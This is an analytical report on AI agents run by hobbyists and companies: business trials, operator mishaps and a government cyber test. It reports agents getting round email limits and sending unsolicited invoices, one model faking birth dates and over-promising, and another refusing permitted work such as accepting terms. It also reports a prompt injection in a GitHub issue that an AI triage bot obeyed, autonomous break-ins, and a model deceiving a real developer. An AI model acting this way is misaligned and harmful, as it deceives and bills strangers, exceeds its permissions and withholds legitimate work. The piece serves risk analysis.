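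Then the agent reached its email provider's sending limit. It bought a subscription to a second provider, Mailjet, and sent another 113 messages before Mailjet temporarily blocked the account as well. It then turned to Stripe, which emails customers when a business invoices them. Those emails rarely go to spam, and the agent's own sending limits did not apply to them.

The agent sent 50 invoices for audits that the recipients had not ordered and it had not carried out. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether an uninvited invoice might be too aggressive, but concluded that the free report had already made these people potential customers, so billing them for the next product was a normal sales step.

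The agent seems to have sent invoices mainly to deliver advertising, which it called "a legitimate workaround for delivery", but each recipient got a bill from a stranger. If anyone had paid by mistake, the payment would have counted as revenue and put Qwen first among the seven.

Grok's agent used the same method after its email service capped it, sending $81 of unsolicited invoices. Together the two agents account for the $12,431 in Bottleneck Labs' headline. Two models from different companies arrived at this method independently, which suggests that the situation encouraged it. Both had a blocked email account, a working Stripe account and a goal expressed only in money.

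The email providers' limits slowed the agents down but did not stop them. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and cancelled all the invoices after seeing complaints from recipients. A hobbyist who was asleep, or who never read the agent's inbox, might have seen the complaints much later.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), published on 5 December, was the first trial to attract real customers. It compared three of the newest models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November.

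The agents worked through Pion, which gave every business a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email. Agents could also start helper agents. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes four rules: the agents could not contact strangers uninvited, had to offer easy refunds, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. The first rule prohibited almost everything the Bottleneck agents had tried in August.

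The 15 businesses made 12 sales, all through Google adverts, and lost $2,742. Each model's average in the table is based on the results of its five businesses. The last row is an estimate of what the businesses spent, calculated by adding revenue to losses.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of each business | $177, $95, $104, $503, $134 | $18, $30, $81, $254, $64 | $303, $130, $273, $311, $265 |
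| Total loss | $1,013 | $447 | $1,282 |
| Average loss | $202.60 | $89.40 | $256.40 |
| Sales | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Revenue | $697.91 | $0 | $128 |
| Estimated spending | $1,711 | $447 | $1,410 |

Astra's total happens to equal Saul's headline loss, but the two figures are unrelated.

Fable's most successful businesses served people with an urgent practical need. Rescheck Desk sold builders the energy reports they need for a permit. It made four sales worth $316 and earned back about 70 cents for each dollar it spent. Same Day Funeral Programs took $338 from two customers but spent about $840, giving it both the highest revenue and the largest loss of all 15 businesses.

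A single business can change these averages a lot. Without the funeral programmes, Fable's average loss would fall from $203 to $128. More than half of Astra's total loss came from one business, Gathered Portrait, which had a larger loss than all but one of Fable's five businesses. The trial covered only five businesses per model over three days in the run-up to Christmas, so the order of the models could easily change in another trial.

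### How a model won without selling anything

Andon ranked the models by average profit, and Astra won with the smallest loss. Faisal quotes Andon as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, and turned down a Santa actor who was available in time.

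All 15 businesses lost money, so a business that did nothing at all would have done better. Astra did set up five businesses and advertise them a little, but then mostly declined to risk more. Andon said this decision was based more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

The pessimism was right for these 77 hours. Fable's businesses got back about 41 cents for every dollar they spent, and Neon's got back 9 cents. Over a longer period, however, an owner might willingly lose money in the first few days to learn which adverts work. Neither such learning nor finding customers counts towards the ranking. Fable's 11 sales are more informative about what agents can do in the world than Astra's first place.

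Andon concludes that current models cannot yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close. Fable's advertising results give some support to the second half of that. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, whereas Faisal gives a typical rate of about 4% for businesses that people run. If Fable had matched that rate with the same spending and the same average sale:

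- its sales would have risen from 11 to about 26;
- its revenue would have risen from $698 to about $1,642;
- its five businesses together would have lost about $69 instead of $1,013.

This is optimistic because it assumes that the extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil and leaves out the cost of running the model. But it suggests that Fable's businesses needed roughly twice as many buyers from the same adverts, a much smaller gap than the one between the Bottleneck agents and their first customer.

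The trials can't show why MMM-Bench went so much better than the August trial. Fable is a newer model than any the Bottleneck agents used, but Pion also gave it working payment cards and advertising accounts. The ban on unsolicited messages may have helped too, by pushing the agents towards people already searching for a product.

### Birth dates and requests for help

Opening an account often requires a date of birth. An AI agent doesn't have one, so it must make one up, give up or find a person to help. The three models in MMM-Bench handled such problems differently.

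Neon was the most independent and completed tasks that the other two passed to a human. But twice it did so by entering an invented birth date, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false date because it would be "a false statement about identity". Astra would not even accept a website's terms of service on behalf of its business, and filed 21 requests for human help. That caution is defensible, since accepting terms can commit a company to a contract, but having to wait for a person before registering for anything slows a business down.

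Some of Neon's autonomy therefore came from its willingness to lie. An operator who counts only how often an agent interrupts them would rate Neon the best of the three, but the people who received its forms or bought from it might well disagree.

According to Faisal, the rules prohibited human help, but the agents could ask for it and evidently did. It is unclear how many of these requests a person acted on. Andon had already done an important part of the work by providing the bank accounts.

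Identity checks probably stop many less well-equipped agents altogether. *Case File #0781*, an anonymous and undated account of a company run entirely by agents, reports no revenue and no users after 781 rounds of work. It attributes the failure of all the company's sales channels, of which there were at least 13, to phone verification, proof of domain ownership and similar checks. Nobody can verify these claims, and a bad product could have produced the same result. But Saul had met the same obstacles on Reddit and Product Hunt, and agents did reach buyers in MMM-Bench, where a company had opened the accounts in advance.

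### The computing bill

The losses in MMM-Bench do not include the cost of running the models, which Andon did not publish. Bottleneck's August trial offers a rough guide. Seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in 72 hours, or $400 each. At the same hourly rate:

- one agent would cost about $428 for 77 hours;
- fifteen would cost about $6,400;
- the total loss would rise from $2,742 to about $9,200.

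On these assumptions, none of the 15 businesses earned enough to pay for its model, let alone its adverts. The ranking might also change, because Astra's businesses lost $167 less than Neon's on average, and a difference in computing costs could cancel out or double that gap.

The estimate could be far off because the models have different prices and an agent that sleeps for 40 hours costs much less than one that works throughout. Bottleneck's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its seven agents together used 274 million input tokens, fewer than Saul used in July, but their computing cost about eight times what Saul's appears to have cost. The two counts may treat repeated text differently. Even a quarter of the estimated cost for December would increase the reported loss by more than half.

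### A profitable year in a simulation

The same kinds of model appear to manage a business very well in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent finds suppliers, haggles by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned nothing in either Bottleneck trial, finished with $9,619.

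In the simulation, some suppliers overcharge or deliver something different from what they advertised, others go out of business, and customers demand expensive refunds. AutoGPT could not stay organised while working on a short list of campfire songs, and an agent must stay organised through thousands of messages to do well here.

But the simulation provides customers. The machine already stands in a public place, and its sales depend on things like the weather, the season and the price. The agent never has to persuade a stranger that its business exists, get past a check for bots or open a bank account. Saul spent most of its day on those tasks. Sol's two results are therefore compatible, since the model can manage a business that has customers but was very poor at getting them.

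The length of the trials also explains some of the difference. Sol's simulated profit of $9,119 comes to about $25 a day. At that rate, a business would make about $80 in the 77 hours of MMM-Bench, before paying for a website or advertising, so even a capable agent could easily have shown a loss.

### Andon's shops and café

Andon's physical shops have run for much longer than three days, with poor results so far. Andon Labs began with vending machines, and by August 2025 it had seven in the offices of AI companies and their neighbours, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon's staff to refill the machines.

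An agent called Claudius lost money running an early shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic says its employees talked the agent into selling them products, notably tungsten cubes, well below cost. Wall Street Journal reporters later manipulated the agent running another such shop into giving away its whole stock. These customers were playing a game with the agents, like the people who paid to argue with Freysa, and a shop in an AI company's office is bound to attract more customers like these than most shops do.

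In 2026 Andon signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 to open and manage it. About five months later, $60,000 was left. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found an odd mixture of games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, and no other customers. According to the reporter, revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The shop was using up about $8,000 a month, though not all of that was a loss, because some of it presumably paid for goods still on the shelves.

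The early news from Andon's café in Stockholm was much better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared in May, two weeks after Andon gave the lease and budget to an agent called Mona. Many people will visit a café once because an AI runs it, so two good weeks are weak evidence of a sound business. A year's accounts that included wages, rent and computing would be much stronger evidence.

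The San Francisco shop also shows how much human work an "AI-run" business can require. Luna deals with suppliers and tracks deliveries, while human employees do all the physical work. The agent has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson calls Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility when staff need time off. But he describes the job as "almost like I'm running the store", and he sometimes ignores Luna's requests because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

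## What the record shows about incautious users

The clerk in Andon's San Francisco shop can ignore an agent's bad request, but an agent at home usually has only its operator to restrain it. Many operators either turned off an obvious safeguard or never set one up. Some were experts, including Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, and Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI when his agent gave away its coins.

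### Seven operators

| Operator | Background | Missing safeguard | Supervision | When they stopped the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson Greathouse Fall (HustleGPT) | Brand designer | None, since he carried out every step | Constant | After four weeks, for lack of time |
| ChaosGPT's operator | Unknown | Approval of commands, which they turned off | Filmed the first run | Unknown |
| Chris Boyd | Software engineer | A limit on messages | Unknown | Unknown, but after more than 500 messages |
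| Summer Yue | Alignment director at Meta | A setting that blocks deletion | Watched from her phone | Apparently within minutes |
| MJ Rathbun's operator | Unknown | Approval of blog posts | Short messages, mostly questions | About six days after the attack |
| Nik Pash (Lobstar Wilde) | OpenAI employee | A spending cap or approval of payments | Restarted the agent and told it to carry on | Did not stop it |
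| "Andrew" (the gym booking) | Works in the AI industry | Approval of changes to bookings | Gave requests and read the replies | Asked it to undo the damage, too late |

At least four of the seven worked in software or AI, so ignorance of computers can't explain much of their lack of caution. Most of them also knew about the risk in general terms. AutoGPT's manual warned ChaosGPT's operator against continuous mode, and Pash wrote afterwards that he had understood the dangers. Yue had even told her agent to "confirm before acting", according to a post quoted by Krebs on Security, and then watched it race through her inbox.

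Each expert was unaware of a specific way their own set-up would fail. Yue had not foreseen that a large inbox would trigger compaction, and Pash had not noticed that his agent's notes left out 52 million coins. Expertise may make such accidents more likely, because confident users grant broader permissions and move sooner from a test inbox to a real one. The most cautious reaction to any of these programs came from a student, Clayton O'Dell, who read AutoGPT's warning and deleted everything.

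Safeguards are also a daily inconvenience for the operator. An agent that asks before each email or payment is much less useful, and MJ Rathbun's operator repeatedly told it not to ask. A person can fully understand the risk and still decide that the convenience is worth it.

Yue ran to her computer when her emails started disappearing, while MJ Rathbun's operator let the agent work for six more days after its attack on Scott Shambaugh. One difference is that Yue was losing something of her own, whereas the attack did the operator no harm. People tend to react faster when the loss is theirs, though two cases can't establish a rule, and Yue also happened to be watching at the time.

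### The argument from one reckless user

The Center for AI Safety used ChaosGPT in 2023 to argue that the restraint of most users offers little protection. Its argument has three premises:

1. Many people can run a capable agent without anyone's permission.
2. At least one of them will tell it to do something terrible.
3. The agent can cause severe harm if somebody asks it to.

If all three are true, severe harm follows even though nearly everybody behaves well. Safety then has to come from something other than users' good behaviour, such as the model, the services it uses or the defences of its targets.

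The second premise is very easy to satisfy. Suppose each user has a one in 100,000 chance of giving the worst instruction, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* users does so is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*N*, which is about 63% with 100,000 users and over 99% with 500,000. Within six days of AutoGPT's release, somebody had published a video of an agent with orders to destroy humanity.

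The third premise was false at the time, as the Center for AI Safety recognised, so the argument was a warning about later systems.

The Center for AI Safety called this an example of the "unilateralist's curse". Philosophers usually apply that term to well-meaning people who can each act alone and who judge the risks differently. The person who most underestimates the danger goes ahead, and everyone else has to live with the result. The term fits Pash or MJ Rathbun's operator much better than ChaosGPT's operator, who asked for destruction and may well have been joking.

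The argument therefore needs a separate version for careless users. Some operator will almost certainly leave out an important safeguard, but the argument must also assume that the agent will then cause severe harm without anyone asking it to. That assumption is stronger than the third premise, because it concerns what the agent tends to do as well as what it can do.

### Power that other people grant

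In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the main reason for doubting that a more capable model makes a reckless user much more dangerous. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect people and organisations to stay in control of it. In a later restatement in their newsletter of the same name, they argue that harm occurs when somebody deploys a system, at the end of a long chain of events in which other people can intervene at many points. An agent can't get a bank card or customers by improving its own design.

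Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains leads to the absurd conclusion that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin could do so much because millions of people carried out his orders, and a clever agent on a Mac mini has no such following.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, partly because organisations have to change their structures and rules before they can use it. But a hobbyist has no legal department and can give an agent full access to a computer in an afternoon. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, but nobody is paid to watch a hobbyist's agent overnight.

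They also say that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The accidents support this claim, since simple safeguards would have prevented most of them. A daily spending cap is easy to program, but Pash hadn't set one. A control that is easy to build does little good if it is optional and the people who most need it don't use it.

Neither view depends on users being sensible, and both would support limits that a careless operator can't easily remove. They differ on whether limits outside the model will be enough once the model is very capable.

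### Who paid for the mistakes

Operators lost fairly little, and they could lose only what they had given the agent. Fall's purchases, a night of running AutoGPT and Yue's emails were all minor losses. The theft from aixbt was much larger, but an intruder was responsible and the account was closer to a business than a hobby.

Strangers had no such limit on their losses. People who bought GOAT at its peak lost nearly everything if they held on, and buyers of LOBSTAR paid for most of Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift. These buyers had at least chosen to gamble. Much of what they lost went to traders who sold earlier, so the fall in a coin's total value greatly exaggerates the harm.

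Shambaugh, Boyd's contacts and the person who lost a place in a gym class had not chosen to take the risk. Neither had the job seekers who received unsolicited emails in Bottleneck Labs' August trial. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because the person who decides how much care to take doesn't suffer it. Even a rational operator therefore has a reason to be less careful than strangers would want.

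In several cases, the users' carelessness itself plainly extended the agents' reach. Boyd's agent and MJ Rathbun already had a direct channel to other people, so without a check, mistakes that would have stayed private became public.

But carelessness was neither necessary nor sufficient for a large effect. Truth Terminal reached tens of thousands of coin buyers although Andy Ayrey made every payment himself, while ChaosGPT ran without approvals and had 19 followers the next day. The difference was mostly due to other people's interest, which an operator can't create by switching off a safeguard.

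Carelessness rarely helped an agent towards its goal and usually caused a mishap for somebody else. Andrew got his extra classes and Lobstar Wilde's mistake earned it trading fees, but matplotlib still rejected MJ Rathbun's code and Boyd gained nothing.

### A small share of a large number

Individually minor mishaps can add up if enough people run agents. The total harm to others in a year is roughly the number of operators, times the share who are careless, times the chance that a careless operator's agent has an accident, times the average harm per accident. The following figures are invented to show how these interact:

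- **Careless operators:** 1% of 200,000 is 2,000.
- **Accidents:** if one in ten of their agents has an accident in a year, there are 200.
- **Total harm:** at $100 each, the accidents cost strangers $20,000.

If 99% of 200,000 users are careful, 2,000 are still careless, so a campaign to make users more responsible will never reach them all. But $20,000 a year is a trivial sum for a whole country, and less than the agent Luna's shop uses up in three months.

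If one of the 200 accidents instead costs $50 million and the others still cost $100, the total rises about 2,500-fold, although the number of careless people hasn't changed. Almost all of the harm now comes from one agent, and nobody could predict that from the average cost of the other 199 accidents.

The two views disagree about how much damage a single agent can do. If the worst accident is a few hundred spam messages, a careless minority is a nuisance that ordinary complaints and refunds can deal with. But even one careless operator in 200,000 may be too many if an agent can do $50 million of damage.

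The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent, but thousands of agents can fail together because they run the same software. This happened in the attack that spread OpenClaw through the coding assistant Cline. According to Krebs on Security, it began with one GitHub report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. An AI system that sorted these reports followed the instruction. The attacker then exploited several more flaws to get a malicious package into Cline's official update, which affected computers whose owners had not been careless.

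### The cases that never became news

Nobody knows how many people run these agents, so nobody can work out how often they go wrong. The nearest figures are OpenClaw's 247,000 or so stars on GitHub and the roughly 17,000 human accounts in Moltbook's leaked database, which leaves out everyone who never joined the site. Five OpenClaw agents gave rise to the best-known incidents of 2026: those of Boyd, Yue, Andrew, Pash and MJ Rathbun's operator. Dividing five by each figure gives:

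- one incident per 3,400 operators, using Moltbook's accounts;
- one per 49,400, using GitHub's stars.

Neither figure is a true accident rate, because the denominators differ nearly fifteenfold and measure different things, and five is only the number of incidents that became famous.

Counts of badly secured installations are no better a substitute, since they range from hundreds to 245,000. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* gives over 1,800, but an AI wrote that entry's summary from press coverage. Incident databases that depend on the press omit incidents journalists miss, so they can't correct for the bias in the news.

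Experts may be prominent among the known cases partly because their accidents are more likely to be reported. An alignment director who loses control of an agent makes an attractive story, whereas a dentist with the same problem probably wouldn't make the news. Suppose that experts have 100 accidents and other people have 1,000. If the press covers 10% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, readers will see ten stories about experts and five about everyone else. Experts would then feature in two-thirds of the stories after having 9% of the accidents. The known cases prove that expertise doesn't always prevent accidents, but they don't show that experts are worse than other users.

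Successes go unreported as well. Someone whose agent earns a steady $300 a month has little reason to publish the method, especially if competitors could copy it. People who sell courses or coins do have a reason to publicize success, so the published successes are likely to be exaggerated.

Crime is probably the most serious gap in the record. Careful criminals don't publicize what their agents do, and their victims may never learn that an agent was involved. Shambaugh knew only because he had looked at the agent's profile.

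The way journalists label cases also skews the record. They call a private individual a hobbyist when an agent told to tidy an inbox gets it wrong, but they report the story as cybercrime when the same person tells an agent to break into companies. A collection of hobbyist cases therefore excludes many of the people who use agents to do harm on purpose, and makes agents look less harmful than they are.

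In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division described a Russian-speaking attacker who had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. Amazon judged the attacker's technical skills to be limited, according to Krebs on Security. The attacker used AI to help plan the attacks and build tools, and mostly got in through exposed management pages and weak passwords. When a target was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

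That reach was far greater than in any hobbyist case before GOAT, which had tens of thousands of buyers, and it did not depend on anyone's goodwill. The operation was also much less autonomous, because a person chose the targets and assembled the components.

Such attacks became more common during the autumn. On 22 September, Martin (2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but attacks had not risen to match. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

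The agency attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to ready-made hacking programs combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Hobbyists can download many of the same programs and models. But the agency also says that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their agents are easy to detect for now, and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. Up to November, then, deliberate misuse mostly harmed organisations that had neglected basic precautions, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

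### GPT-6.2 Astra and the hardened network

The strongest evidence that this could change comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it uses to test whether a model can break in by itself. In the institute's earlier networks, the designers had planted a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy has no planted route, and it follows many of the defensive practices that security experts recommend.

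The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models got through in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details for each model:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
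| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer. The quickest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A hobbyist could afford that or the median cost, which is less than half the average computing bill for an agent in Bottleneck Labs' August trial.

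GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every attempt, also ran GutCheck in July and could not post on Reddit. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better with customers, making no sales in Andon's trial. But a break-in, unlike a sale, doesn't need anyone's consent, so a model that is bad at business can still be good at hacking, as Astra's success on Zero Energy shows.

An agent that finds a security flaw can take access that nobody granted, which is a problem for the view that agents have only the power others give them. Andrew's agent, running on a much older model, had already taken such access on a tiny scale with a gym's booking system.

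The test differs from a hobbyist's situation in several ways, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes most of them.

| | Zero Energy | A hobbyist's agent and a real company |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against hacking | Off | On in the public version of the model |
| Starting point | Some internal access, through a set-up error, but no login | Usually outside the network |
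| Defenders | Automated controls only | Possibly a security team that responds |
| Internet access | Off | On |
| Size of the network | Small, with no cloud systems or real users | Usually larger, with more ways in and more to search |
| Goal | Break in | Usually something else, such as making money |

The first three differences made the test easier than a real attack would be. The lack of internet access probably made it harder, and the small network could have made it easier or harder. The institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do. The result doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use the public version to break into a company's systems. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, and it vets people who want fuller access for security work.

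The test resembles the hobbyist set-up in one respect: in both, the model gets only a high-level goal. OpenAI puts a model in its highest category of cyber risk if, among other things, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal". The institute's results support that rating for both Astra models. When AutoGPT's users supplied such a goal in 2023, the model couldn't do much with it.

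Safeguards on a commercial model protect strangers from careless users as long as those users can't get the same ability elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a company's monitoring. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that such models were about four months behind the best closed ones in hacking skill. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, but asking again got past the refusal.

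If a four-month lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, a downloadable model of similar skill would arrive around March 2027. With a ten-month lag, the upper end of the range for 2025, it would arrive around September. The AI Security Institute cautions that the recent lag doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps that closed models made in spring 2026, so these dates could be much too early.

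A careless operator would still have to set the agent on a course that led to hacking. An accident at the AI Security Institute suggests this can happen without an order to attack anyone real. In July 2026 the institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, deliberately leaving internet access on and the developers' filters off, much as they would be on a hobbyist's machine running an open model. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and tried to deceive a real programmer.

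Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. The rate for hobbyists is probably much lower, since the models' task was to attack something and few people ask their assistant to do that. In Andon's trial, GPT-6.2 Astra was so cautious that it wouldn't accept a website's terms of service. But models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. Hobbyists who leave an agent running overnight can't count on containing it, since even specialists with strong reasons to be careful sometimes fail to.

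Narayanan and Kapoor say that a single breakthrough shouldn't cast doubt on their view, because their view concerns how society absorbs technology rather than how good the technology gets. They accept that their ideas about outside barriers will come under much greater strain once agents pass certain thresholds of ability, and they plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early warning of this. They generally answer severe risks with resilience, which here would mean better-defended networks.

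The Zero Energy network was better defended but was still compromised. It is unclear how much the accidental head start contributed. In its next version, the institute plans to test agents that start outside the network separately from agents that already have a foothold.
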